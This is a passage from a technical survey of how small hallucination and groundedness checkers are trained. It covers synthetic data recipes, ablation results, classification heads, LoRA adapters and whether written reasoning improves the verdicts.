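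The filter removes 53% of the broken documents, so a claim with two facts keeps on average 1.9 of its four broken documents. The claim then yields about nine examples instead of 15, and 44% of them are unsupported, close to the 42% among claim-to-document examples in the real data. Without the filter, many supported claims would have been labeled "unsupported" in the training data.

### From a document to claims

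The second procedure, document-to-claim, starts with real documents, because those that GPT-4 writes from a list of facts may not resemble the ones a checker is used on. The researchers collected about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each and divided each article into three chunks. GPT-4 then summarised each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. *MiniCheck* assumes that these summaries are accurate, because language models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short passages. As before, GPT-3.5 split each summary into facts and merged them into subclaims.

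The procedure then makes shortened versions of the chunk, each missing one sentence. GPT-4 checks every fact against each shortened chunk. A subclaim counts as supported only if the shortened chunk supports all of its facts. If a chunk has seven sentences and its summary has two facts, the seven shortened chunks and three subclaims give 21 examples, and GPT-4 has to make 14 checks to label them.

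GPT-4 also checks each summary's facts against the other two chunks of the article. News articles often repeat their main points in different words, so another chunk may also support the claim, though less directly. A chunk that doesn't support the claim is still about the same subject, so it is a harder negative example than a random text.

One of the articles is about the effect of the 2023 Hollywood strikes on cinemas. According to the summary of its second chunk, production delays and postponed films had dashed hopes for the 2024 box office, "costing potentially $500 million". That figure does not appear in the chunk. One sentence says that three big postponed films would cost "perhaps $400 million", and another says that smaller films could have brought in $100 million or more. A checker has to add the two amounts, so it needs both sentences. The first chunk also counts as supporting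 the claim, because it gives an estimated total loss of $400 million to $600 million. The third chunk does not support it.

The example also shows the risk of assuming the summaries are accurate. The article counts the $400 million against the 2023 total, but a reader could easily take the summary to describe a loss in 2024. A strict annotator might call the claim unsupported even with the chunk intact.

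Document-to-claim examples are less balanced than the others, with about 65% unsupported. Their claims are also shorter, averaging 12 words compared with 19 for claim-to-document. The method gets expensive with longer texts. Doubling the length of a chunk doubles both the number of deletions and the amount of text in each check, so GPT-4 has to process about four times as much text.

### What the synthetic data adds

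*MiniCheck* uses 7,000 examples from each procedure and adds 21,000 from ANLI, chosen because earlier entailment models had got them wrong. Training on more of ANLI didn't help.

To measure what the synthetic data contributed, the researchers retrained the 770-million-parameter model with some or all of that data removed. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.7 without the claim-to-document examples and to 71.5 without the document-to-claim examples. Without either, it fell to 59.9. Adding either set of 7,000 examples therefore raised accuracy by about 12 or 13 points, and adding the other raised it by only two or three more.

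The drop to 59.9 understates what the ANLI-only model had learned, because every model in that comparison used the default threshold of 0.5. When the researchers chose the best threshold for each dataset, the model without synthetic data scored 69.1 and the full model 75.1. So more than half of the 15-point gap was due to scores that ranked the claims fairly well but fell on the wrong side of 0.5. The synthetic data made the model about 6 points better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. It also made the default threshold usable, which matters to anyone who has no labelled examples for choosing one.

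Further training on the same 14,000 examples also raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 70.4 to 72.7 at the default threshold, although the set is only 0.3% the size of its original training data.

The researchers also tried asking GPT-4 for examples directly, which would make the elaborate procedure unnecessary if the examples were good. For the simpler version of claim-to-document, they asked GPT-4 for an article that supports a claim through several sentences, and then for a slightly edited article that doesn't. For the simpler version of document-to-claim, GPT-4 changed a few words in an accurate summary to make it wrong. Each simpler version had 7,000 examples, the same number as the original.

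The researchers then tested the models on 2,000 held-out examples from each of the full procedures. Models trained on the simpler data did poorly, and the one trained on altered summaries did worse than guessing on the claim-to-document test. A model trained only on the full claim-to-document data beat all the earlier checkers on document-to-claim examples, and a model trained only on the full document-to-claim data beat them on claim-to-document examples. This is good evidence that the two procedures teach a common skill. The results are weaker evidence against the simpler data, because the test examples came from the procedures the researchers were defending and not from real model output.

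To check the automatic labels, three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each procedure without seeing the automatic ones, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels 80% of the time for claim-to-document and 78% for document-to-claim. With so few examples, these figures could easily be off by ten points.

Human labels weren't perfect either. The researchers' first answers matched the agreed labels 85% and 88% of the time, which probably overstates their accuracy, since they had helped decide those labels. Many of the disputed cases have no clear answer. In one, the claim is that a woman lived with James Ballard and later married him in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The document says the couple lived there after they married, but not where the wedding took place.

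Training can still work with a fifth of the labels wrong, as long as the errors are fairly random. If 80% of a large group of similar supported examples are labelled correctly, the score that minimises the training loss for that group is 0.8. For a group of unsupported examples with the same error rate, it is 0.2. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so random errors make the model less confident without changing most of its verdicts. Consistent errors are worse, because if GPT-4 always labels a certain kind of unsupported inference as supported, the checker will learn to do the same.

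The company Bespoke Labs later used the same recipe to train a larger checker, usually called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training data had 14,000 examples from ANLI and 21,000 synthetic ones. But Bespoke Labs' model card, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, lists 21,000 examples from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic ones, 7,000 of them from each procedure. The card is very likely right, since it comes from the developer and matches the original recipe. Despite the "Llama-3.1" in the card's title, the checker is a fine-tuned version of InternLM2.5-7B, and Llama 3.1 405B was used to write the synthetic examples.

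Bespoke Labs gives much of the credit for the model's accuracy to its own methods of choosing sources and selecting examples, which it keeps secret. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard also describes this selection as "the key for small model performance". Selection may be the key, but the new checker also has about nine times as many parameters as the old one and was trained on data written by a different model. Neither source reports an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, and Bespoke Labs has a commercial interest in which of them gets the credit.

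### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

Even MiniCheck's synthetic claims may be too simple. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the document-to-claim examples with real sentences from six language models. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people and places, and whose links are the relations the document states between them. They then counted the connected links, often called hops, needed to verify each supported claim. A claim that needs several hops is a multi-hop claim.

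About 71% of the document-to-claim examples needed only one hop, compared with 43% of real sentences in summaries and in descriptions written from data, and 51% in answers to questions. Claims with four or more hops made up 1% of the synthetic examples and 5% to 8% of the real ones. These differences arise partly because *MiniCheck* limits its summaries to 15 words and then splits them into smaller subclaims. Lei and colleagues didn't analyse the claim-to-document examples, which are longer and need two sentences for every fact.

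Lei and colleagues use a graph of each document's entities and relations to set the difficulty of their examples in advance. A program picks a chain of three or four links from the graph, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The original document supports this claim. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one relation from the document. This method produced 2,068 examples from the articles *MiniCheck* had used. They made another 14,646 from two collections of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, by turning each question and its answer into a statement.

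No language model has to judge whether a document supports a claim, and Lei and colleagues argue that this lets a checker become more accurate than the model that wrote its data. However, GPT-4o still has to write the claim faithfully and remove the relation completely. More than half of the documents that *MiniCheck* removed information from still supported the claim, so removing information does not guarantee a correct label.

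Adding the new examples to *MiniCheck*'s data improved all three base models that Lei and colleagues tried. With DeBERTa, balanced accuracy rose from 74.1 to 77.2, ahead of GPT-4o at 75.9. With Flan-T5 it rose from 75.5 to 76.7, and with RoBERTa from 74.4 to 75.4. These scores are not comparable with the 74.7 above, because Lei and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset and included one more dataset. They also ran each experiment only once, so a one-point difference may be due to chance.

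Lei and colleagues also tested whether the checkers combine evidence from several sentences. They took real claims that need at least two sentences of a document, deleted one of the necessary sentences, and ran the checkers on both versions. A checker that had relied on the full evidence should change its verdict. Of the claims it had accepted with the full document, the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck rejected only 38% after the deletion, and the corresponding FactCG model rejected 45%. With RoBERTa, the figures were 34% for MiniCheck and 54% for FactCG, but FactCG's percentage was higher because it accepted fewer claims in the first place. Both RoBERTa models judged both versions correctly for 24% of the claims, which implies that FactCG accepted only about 45% of the claims with the full document, compared with 71% for MiniCheck.

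Seo and colleagues found a related weakness in the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. They compared it with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was given nine solved examples in its prompt, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. MiniCheck was only a few points behind on ordinary model output, but the gap was much larger on two harder test sets: Hover, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data.

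| Model | Ordinary model output | Hover | CoverBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 with solved examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI only | 80.8 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck (the same, plus multi-hop data) | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives slightly different numbers, with MiniCheck at 60.0 on CoverBench and o1 at 78.5, but the pattern is the same.

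To close the gap, Seo and colleagues built their own multi-hop data. A language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it, and answers the question from another article that it finds. For example, if an article about computers says that they can execute programs, the model writes the question "What is a computer program?" and answers it from the article on computer programs. Repeating this gives a chain of facts, each with its own source. The model then writes a claim that depends on the whole chain. To make an unsupported example, it leaves out some of the articles or changes a detail in the claim. *MiniCheck*'s data pairs each claim with one document, so it has no examples of this kind.

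Their checker, ClearCheck, was trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. Compared with the same model trained on ANLI alone, it gained 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, but only 0.3 on ordinary output. (The paper reports the first two as relative increases of 12.8% and 7.1%.) The gain on Hover is not very surprising, since both Hover and the new training data consist of chains of Wikipedia facts. CoverBench looks quite different from the training data, so the improvement there is better evidence of a general skill. ClearCheck was still 9 points behind o1 on CoverBench.

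The multi-hop claims alone may not be enough. ClearCheck's training data also includes Llama 3.1 405B's written reasoning for each verdict. When Seo and colleagues trained on the same claims with only the verdicts, the overall score was 80.9, compared with 83.8 for the full method and 81.1 for the model trained on ANLI with reasoning. A label of "unsupported" on a long chain of facts doesn't show which link is missing, so it may be hard to learn from.

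### Planted errors and specialist documents

All of these methods create unsupported examples mainly by removing evidence. FactCC (2019) used the older approach of leaving the document unchanged and inserting an error into the claim. *MiniCheck* argues that this prepares a checker only for the types of error its developers thought of, and that newer language models make new types.

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, nevertheless returned to planting errors, using a language model instead of simple rules. The model damages correct claims in nine ways. Some are familiar, such as swapping a name, but others are more subtle. One turns a forecast into a fact, so "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another shortens a technical term until its meaning changes, as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue". The nine methods fall into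 six categories, adapted from an earlier classification that Bai and colleagues say covers about 99% of hallucinations.

Developers who plant errors know exactly what is wrong with each claim, so the training data can include the type of error, an explanation and a correction. The labels also seem more accurate. When human experts reviewed 100 of the 15,660 training examples, they agreed 95% of the time that the planted errors were valid. This isn't the same measurement as *MiniCheck*'s 80% and 78%, but a deliberate error is plausibly easier to verify than the absence of evidence.

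The test results give some support to *MiniCheck*'s objection. On a benchmark of the same kinds of planted errors, where models had to name the type of error, the best checker from Bai and colleagues scored 92.3, about 28 points ahead of the best general model, GPT-4o, at 64.7. On FRANK, a set of errors made by summarisation models, the same checker scored 77.2, only 0.1 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 with one solved example, while GPT-5 scored 76.5. The tasks also differ, however, because the FRANK scores only measure whether a model detected an error.

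For a specialist subject, developers can train an existing checker further on synthetic data from that field. *FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) did this for finance, training a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 14,304 examples based on company filings. The method collects claims about numbers and then mostly edits the documents. It may delete the evidence, alter a figure, assign a figure to the wrong year or company, or insert a detail that conflicts with the claim. Two language models reviewed every example, and Sharma and colleagues kept only those whose labels both models agreed with.

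The F1 score rose from 67.3 to 86.4 on a test set made by the same method. On two financial test sets from other researchers, it rose from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7. These smaller gains are a better guide to what the training achieved, and they are still large.

Sharma and colleagues also removed each kind of example in turn. Supported claims that paraphrased the document mattered most. Without them, the checker recognised only 53% of supported claims, down from 85%, presumably because it had learned to expect the document's own wording. Leaving out the examples with deleted evidence or altered figures made almost no difference, perhaps because the checker learned similar things from the other kinds. A checker needs varied examples of correct claims as well as convincing errors, though most work on synthetic data concentrates on the errors.

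Synthetic data helps less when a field already has human-labelled training data. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, added generated examples to two existing sets of health and science claims. They had a language model summarise source documents, split the summaries into facts and record in a table which sentences support which facts. They then used the table to label new pairs of texts and claims. F1 improved by at most 0.019 on one set and 0.049 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

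## Training the model: a bare verdict, a marked span or an explanation

The same labelled examples can train checkers with different kinds of output. MiniCheck returns only a score. Other checkers mark the sentence or words that lack support, and since 2025 several have produced reasoning or an explanation along with the verdict. Generating this extra text takes computing time, so it matters whether the text makes the verdicts more accurate or only easier to use.

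### How a model produces a score

Small checkers often start from an *encoder*, a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. It splits the document and the claim into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens. One vector, h, stands for the whole input. Developers add a *classification head*, a small layer with learned weights w and a constant b, which turns that vector into the probability that the document supports the claim:

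p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

If w · h + b is 1.6, the score is 0.83. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa versions of MiniCheck are encoders of this kind.

A generative model needs no new layer, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck uses the probability of the answer "1" as its score. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful calculation for a family of IBM models that answer "Yes" if a text is ungrounded and "No" if it isn't. Such a model may spread its probability over several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", so the method takes the 20 most likely tokens, adds up the probabilities of those that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and divides the first sum by the total of the two. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" has 0.15 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.75 / 0.95, or 0.79. Anyone who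 replaces MiniCheck with Granite Guardian has to reverse the threshold, because a high score from Granite Guardian means that the claim is unsupported.

Both kinds of model usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a supported claim and y = 0 for an unsupported one, the loss on one example is:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A score of 0.83 gives a loss of 0.19 if the claim is supported and 1.77 if it isn't. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 or 4.61 in the same two cases. The loss keeps falling as a correct score moves closer to 0 or 1, so training favours more confidence even in verdicts that are already right. This is probably one reason most checkers' scores lie near those extremes.

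### What a bigger model adds

*MiniCheck* trained three models of two sizes, and Bespoke Labs later added a much larger one.

| Version of MiniCheck | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 14,000, after AlignScore's 4.7 million | 72.7 |
| DeBERTa | 355 million | 35,000 | 72.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 |
| InternLM2.5 (Bespoke Labs) | 7 billion | 35,000 | 77.4 |

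The two encoders tie, although one was trained on over a hundred times as much data as the other. *MiniCheck* attributes Flan-T5's two-point lead to its size. Size may be the reason, but Flan-T5 also differs in design and earlier training, and its lead is uneven. Flan-T5 beats the RoBERTa version by six points on one set of news summaries and trails it by almost three on two sets of answers to questions.

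The 77.4 isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the benchmark had grown from ten datasets to eleven. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scores for each dataset, and the larger model averages 76.8 on the original ten. With nine times as many parameters and new training data, it therefore scores about two points higher than the smaller model. More than half of that gain comes from one dataset of sentences from Wikipedia, where the score rose from 72.2 to 83.0. The larger model scores four points lower on the news summaries where Flan-T5 did so well.

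### A guard model and an adapter

Granite Guardian, one of IBM's two approaches to checking groundedness, is a general guard model that also checks for violence, profanity and attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. It comes in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the text to check, a definition of one risk, and a question about whether that risk is present. Users can replace the groundedness definition with their own, although Padhi and colleagues warn that custom definitions need testing.

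The groundedness training data combined two entailment datasets with two question-answering datasets, and a language model wrote plausible wrong answers. In one example, the document says that the singer Peggy Seeger is American and has lived in Britain for more than 30 years. The wrong answer gives her nationality as British, so a checker has to distinguish nationality from long residence.

On nine datasets from *TRUE*, the 8-billion-parameter Guardian had an average AUROC of 0.854, against 0.873 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The 2-billion-parameter Guardian scored 0.800. The larger Guardian thus detects this risk almost as well as MiniCheck, although it also covers many others. The biggest gap between the two, 0.719 against 0.817, is on the summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, which often add material from outside the article. The wrong answers invented to train Guardian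 mostly misuse material from inside the document, which may be why it does worse there. Performance doesn't depend only on size, since WeCheck, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 0.850.

IBM's other method leaves a general model unchanged and trains a small add-on for it. Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use LoRA, a common technique for this. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

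W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. This adapter has a rank of 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Training changes only B and A, so one copy of the model can write an answer with the adapter off and check it with the adapter on.

The adapter reads the whole conversation, the retrieved passages and the final answer, whose sentences a program has numbered. For each sentence, it returns a faithfulness range, in steps of 0.1, or a note that the sentence can't be judged. Because its input includes the earlier turns, it can in principle work out who "he" refers to, which a checker that receives one sentence can't do. The adapter's training labels came from an older entailment-based method.

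Danilevsky and colleagues tested it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any sentence scored below 0.1.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
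| Granite adapter | 67.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the model flags. GPT-4 Turbo caught the most hallucinated answers, but two-thirds of the answers it flagged had no hallucination. The adapter beat the Llama result reported in the RAGTruth paper without using that paper's human labels, though it also had a newer base model. The very low threshold of 0.1 is reasonable for whole answers because a checker has ten chances to raise a false alarm in a ten-sentence answer. A threshold that suits whole answers may be too lenient for single sentences.

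### Learning from pairs

Cross-entropy treats every example separately. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, first train an encoder on pairs of examples, so they need very few labels. Their method, CPIL, translates each document and claim into French, Spanish and Chinese and back into English, producing three paraphrases that should keep the original label.

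Two versions of the same example form a positive pair. Two examples with the same document but opposite labels form a negative pair. With four versions of everything, one example yields six positive pairs, and two opposing examples yield 16 negative ones. Training then moves the vectors of positive pairs together and those of negative pairs apart:

loss = max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 1.5)

d⁺ and d⁻ are the distances between the two vectors in a positive pair and a negative pair. If d⁺ is 0.2 and d⁻ is 0.9, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero only when the negative pair is at least 1.5 further apart than the positive one. The paper defines d as cosine similarity, but that would push positive pairs apart and pull negative pairs together, so it presumably means cosine distance. The developers then attach a classification head and train with cross-entropy as usual.

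Lin and colleagues used about 1% of the 16,700 labelled examples released with *FactCG*, or roughly 170, and made about 4,000 pairs from them. Their checker averaged an F1 of 79.1 over 11 datasets, against 77.1 for FactCG's own checker and 76.5 for MiniCheck. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled examples without the pairing stage scored 76.8.

This would be very useful to a team with unusual documents and little money for labelling, but the result looks fragile. Doubling the number of labels lowered F1 slightly, to 78.6. In the ablations, translating only through French gave 75.6 and only through Spanish 72.0, a larger gap than CPIL's overall lead over MiniCheck. F1 is also a problematic measure here. If it refers to supported claims, a checker that accepted everything would score about 95 on a dataset where 10% of claims are unsupported. CPIL's largest gain over MiniCheck is on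 news summaries, 92.0 against 74.9, but we can't tell from F1 alone whether CPIL caught more errors or just accepted more claims.

### Marking the unsupported part

A *token classifier* applies the classification head to every token of the answer instead of to one vector for the whole input, so it shows which words lack support. Training averages the cross-entropy over those tokens. For the document in which the Knicks beat the Rockets and the summary in which they beat the Bucks, a good token classifier would give "Bucks" a high probability of being unsupported, perhaps 0.96, and give the other words low ones. A program then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. LettuceDetect, released in 2025, is an encoder trained this way on RAGTruth's marked passages.

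Labelling is harder for this kind of training because annotators have to agree on where an error begins and ends. Some errors have no obvious location. In the airline sentence, "experts disagree" is right about labour and wrong about the weather, so an annotator could reasonably mark "weather", "experts disagree" or the whole sentence. When a summary shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", the error is the omission of the other words.

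The Granite adapter marks whole sentences, which avoids some of these arguments. A companion adapter in the same IBM library cites the sentences in the passages that support each sentence of an answer.

For each sentence, the checkers that Bai and colleagues trained on planted errors give the evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. The team used ordinary supervised training on two base models of 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On the team's own benchmark, the Qwen version scored 92.3 for naming the type of error and 87.7 when it also had to label the right sentence.

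On six datasets that require only a verdict, training raised the Qwen model's macro-F1 from 72.5 to 83.7, compared with 81.4 for MiniCheck. The Llama version, trained on the same data, reached only 77.5, so whether the method beat MiniCheck depended on the base model.

The additional output helps the model as well as the reader. When Bai and colleagues trained the Llama version to give only the type of error, it scored 20.6 on their benchmark, where guessing among the seven possible answers would score 14. Adding the evidence raised the score to 53.8, and the complete output raised it to 90.9. Some of that success depends on the source of the errors, however. On a new test set with errors written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the two checkers scored 80.7 and 81.5, about ten points below their scores on the original benchmark. The best general model, o3, scored 45.3 on the new set.

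Generating this much text also took the checkers 34 to 38 seconds per example and cost $7.50 to $8.50 per 1,000 examples. That is roughly a hundred times what FaithLens costs, although FaithLens's inputs are probably shorter. Between 5% and 7% of the outputs were too malformed for a program to read, nearly half of them because the text hit a length limit.

### Training a checker to write explanations

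FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter checker from Si and colleagues, writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then the verdict. Its developers trained it on *FactCG*'s training data, which includes *MiniCheck*'s synthetic examples. These examples had labels but no explanations, so the developers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the reasoning, the explanation and its own verdict for each one. They chose DeepSeek partly because OpenAI doesn't show its reasoning models' full reasoning.

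Three filters then decided which examples to keep:

1. *Label.* If DeepSeek's verdict differs from the label in the dataset, the example goes.
2. *Explanation.* The model that will become the checker, Llama 3.1 8B, estimates the probability of the correct verdict with and without the explanation. The measure is perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by its probability. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90, perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the example stays.
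3. *Diversity.* A program groups similar examples and takes the most central one from each group as a test case. It then puts the candidate in front of each test case as a solved example. The candidate stays if it makes the correct answer more likely in at least half of them.

The label filter probably removes many mistakes, since about a fifth of *MiniCheck*'s automatic labels disagreed with human ones. It also removes correctly labelled cases that DeepSeek got wrong, which may be the hard cases a checker most needs. The diversity filter doesn't compare candidates with each other, so it could keep many near-copies of a useful example.

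Supervised training on the remaining examples teaches Llama to imitate DeepSeek's output. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several outputs for each case and training makes the better ones more likely. An output earns one point each for a correct verdict, the right format and a useful explanation. To test the explanation, the developers show it to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that hasn't been fine-tuned, along with the document and the claim. The explanation earns its point if this weaker model then gives the correct verdict.

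Suppose the model writes three outputs about the airline sentence. The first calls the sentence unsupported and explains that Trippler accepts the point about the weather. The weaker model agrees, so this output earns 3. The second gives the same verdict but says only that the claim "goes too far". The weaker model doesn't agree, so this output earns 2. The third accepts the sentence and leads the weaker model to accept it too, so it earns 1, for the format. The average is 2, so training makes the first output more likely and the third less likely. If all three had earned the same reward, comparing them would have given no training signal.

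The explanation reward has loopholes. An explanation that only states the right verdict might lead the weaker model to that verdict without giving any evidence, and an empty explanation earns the reward whenever the weaker model would have been right anyway.

Si and colleagues retrained the checker with parts of the method removed. They also had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

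| Version | Macro-F1 | Average explanation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No supervised stage | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Supervised training on verdicts only | 79.1 | – |
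| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 56.3 | 71.9 |

Removing either training stage lowers the score by three or four points, so either stage alone provides much of the benefit. Filtering the training examples matters more than either stage. Without filtering, the checker had almost twice as many examples but scored five points lower. Removing only the label filter causes more than half of that loss. The explanation filter and the explanation reward hardly affect the verdicts but add six or seven points to the explanation score. The method also works on smaller models. A 3-billion-parameter version based on Qwen2.5 scored 83.4.

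FaithLens's explanations scored 90.4, compared with 84.1 for GPT-4o, 94.4 for GPT-5.2 and 77.3 for ClearCheck's reasoning. GPT-4.1 rated each model's explanations only where that model's verdict was correct, so the models were rated on different sets of cases. The scores also exclude explanations of wrong verdicts, where a fluent argument could do the most harm. In a comparison on 120 samples, people found FaithLens more informative than GPT-4o in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. They found GPT-4o more readable in 23% and FaithLens more readable in 15%. The rest were ties.

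### Reasoning in smaller models

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied the idea to a 1-billion-parameter model, a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning for 30,400 labelled examples, and the researchers kept the 24,100 for which its verdict matched the label. After supervised training on these, the model had a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, just above the 77.4 of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But the training examples came from LLM-AggreFact's own development set, so ThinknCheck, unlike MiniCheck, was trained on the same kinds of documents and claims as in the test, labelled by the same annotators.

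Applying reinforcement learning to the supervised version of this model lowered its balanced accuracy from 78.1 to 74.2. The model had drifted towards accepting claims simply because they reused phrases from the document. The reward covered only the format and the verdict, and training lasted just 400 steps, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the gains in FaithLens. A model with 1 billion parameters may also have less to gain from trying out its own reasoning, because so little of that reasoning is good.

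Arithmetic remained difficult for ThinknCheck. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them wrong, and the model judged 52.2% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to its training raised this to 61.0%.

HalluGuard has 4 billion parameters and learns from pairs of good and bad answers. Bergeron and colleagues began with 86,024 web pages. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a report or a dialogue, and then wrote one claim about it. Half of the claims were supported. Two Qwen3 models then assessed each claim, giving reasoning, a verdict and a justification. The developers treated the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as good and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as bad. After two rounds of automatic checks, 75,360 pairs remained.

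The training method, ORPO, teaches the model to imitate the good answer and adds a term that raises that answer's odds relative to the bad one's. This resembles how preference models learn, but here the pairs are meant to differ in the quality of the checking, and the final model gives a verdict instead of a preference score. Two human experts reviewed 100 pairs. They agreed on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the larger model's answer.

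HalluGuard's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 75.7, but Qwen3-4B had already scored 73.8 with the same prompt before this training. The 32-billion-parameter model that HalluGuard learned from scored 77.6. On the RAGTruth part of the benchmark, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (78%) and wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 supported ones (9%). Because supported claims are so common there, 59% of the claims it flagged were supported.

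### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

All of these projects report that reasoning helps, as did Seo and colleagues when they trained ClearCheck, but their findings are based on very different comparisons.

| Checker | With reasoning | Without | Difference between the versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 57.5 | Trained separately on the same examples |
| HalluGuard | 75.7 | 67.6 | Reasoning turned off after training |
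| FaithLens | 86.4 | 79.1 | Also filtering and reinforcement learning |
| ClearCheck | 83.8 | 80.9 | Trained separately on the same claims |

(The first two rows show balanced accuracy and the last two show macro-F1.)

ThinknCheck's gap of 20.6 points is the most striking but probably the least informative, because the version without reasoning scores implausibly low. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck also gives bare verdicts, is about a third of the size and wasn't trained on LLM-AggreFact's examples, yet it scores 72.7. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck without reasoning scored 21.7, while giving every claim the same verdict would score 50. Something other than the missing reasoning must have gone wrong, perhaps in the training or the answer format.

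HalluGuard's comparison tests a model that has learned to reason first but must now answer immediately. A model trained from the start to give bare verdicts might score higher than 67.6. Bergeron and colleagues also count any malformed output as wrong, which could help explain why HalluGuard scored just 48.1, below chance, when they replaced ORPO with supervised training alone.

The FaithLens version without reasoning also lacked the filters and the reinforcement learning. Supervised training with reasoning on filtered data scored 82.6, so reasoning in that stage could account for at most 3.5 of the 7.3 points, and the filters probably account for some of those 3.5. ClearCheck gives the cleanest comparison, with a gain of 2.9 points.

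Reasoning may matter mainly for claims that combine several facts. In tests by Si and colleagues, ClearCheck, which reasons, averaged 80.1, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which doesn't, averaged 80.7. MiniCheck was about a point ahead on the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, but ClearCheck led 80.3 to 74.9 on the multi-hop claims in Hover. ClearCheck had also trained on chains of Wikipedia facts, so its lead there can't be attributed to reasoning alone. However, FactCG's checker, which had multi-hop training data and gives bare verdicts, scored only 73.1 on Hover. It has 435 million parameters, so its small size may have lowered its score.

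A model also has to be capable of useful reasoning. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking raised its macro-F1 on the same tests from 76.8 to 84.4. But Rao and colleagues found that asking the untrained Gemma 3 to reason step by step lowered its balanced accuracy from 55.7 to 51.4. They also found that ThinknCheck did best with medium-length reasoning. It accepted too many claims when its reasoning was very short and rejected too many when it was very long. Hard cases tend to produce long reasoning, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily help.

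These results suggest that teaching a checker to reason adds perhaps three points on average, and more on multi-hop claims. A bare score may be a reasonable choice for checking simple summaries in large numbers, but the reasoning is easier to justify when claims are assembled from several documents.

### Whether the explanation caused the verdict

Even a clear explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. HalluGuard writes its justification after its verdict, so the justification can't have influenced the verdict. FaithLens writes its explanation first, so the explanation can affect the verdict, but the model may already favour one answer before it starts explaining. Its training rewards explanations that lead another model to the right label, whether or not they describe how FaithLens reached its own verdict.

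FaithLens gives two accounts of each verdict, the reasoning and the explanation. GPT-4.1 scored the reasoning 75.5 on average and the explanation 90.4. The explanation is easier to read because the developers trained it to be, but that doesn't show it is the more accurate account.

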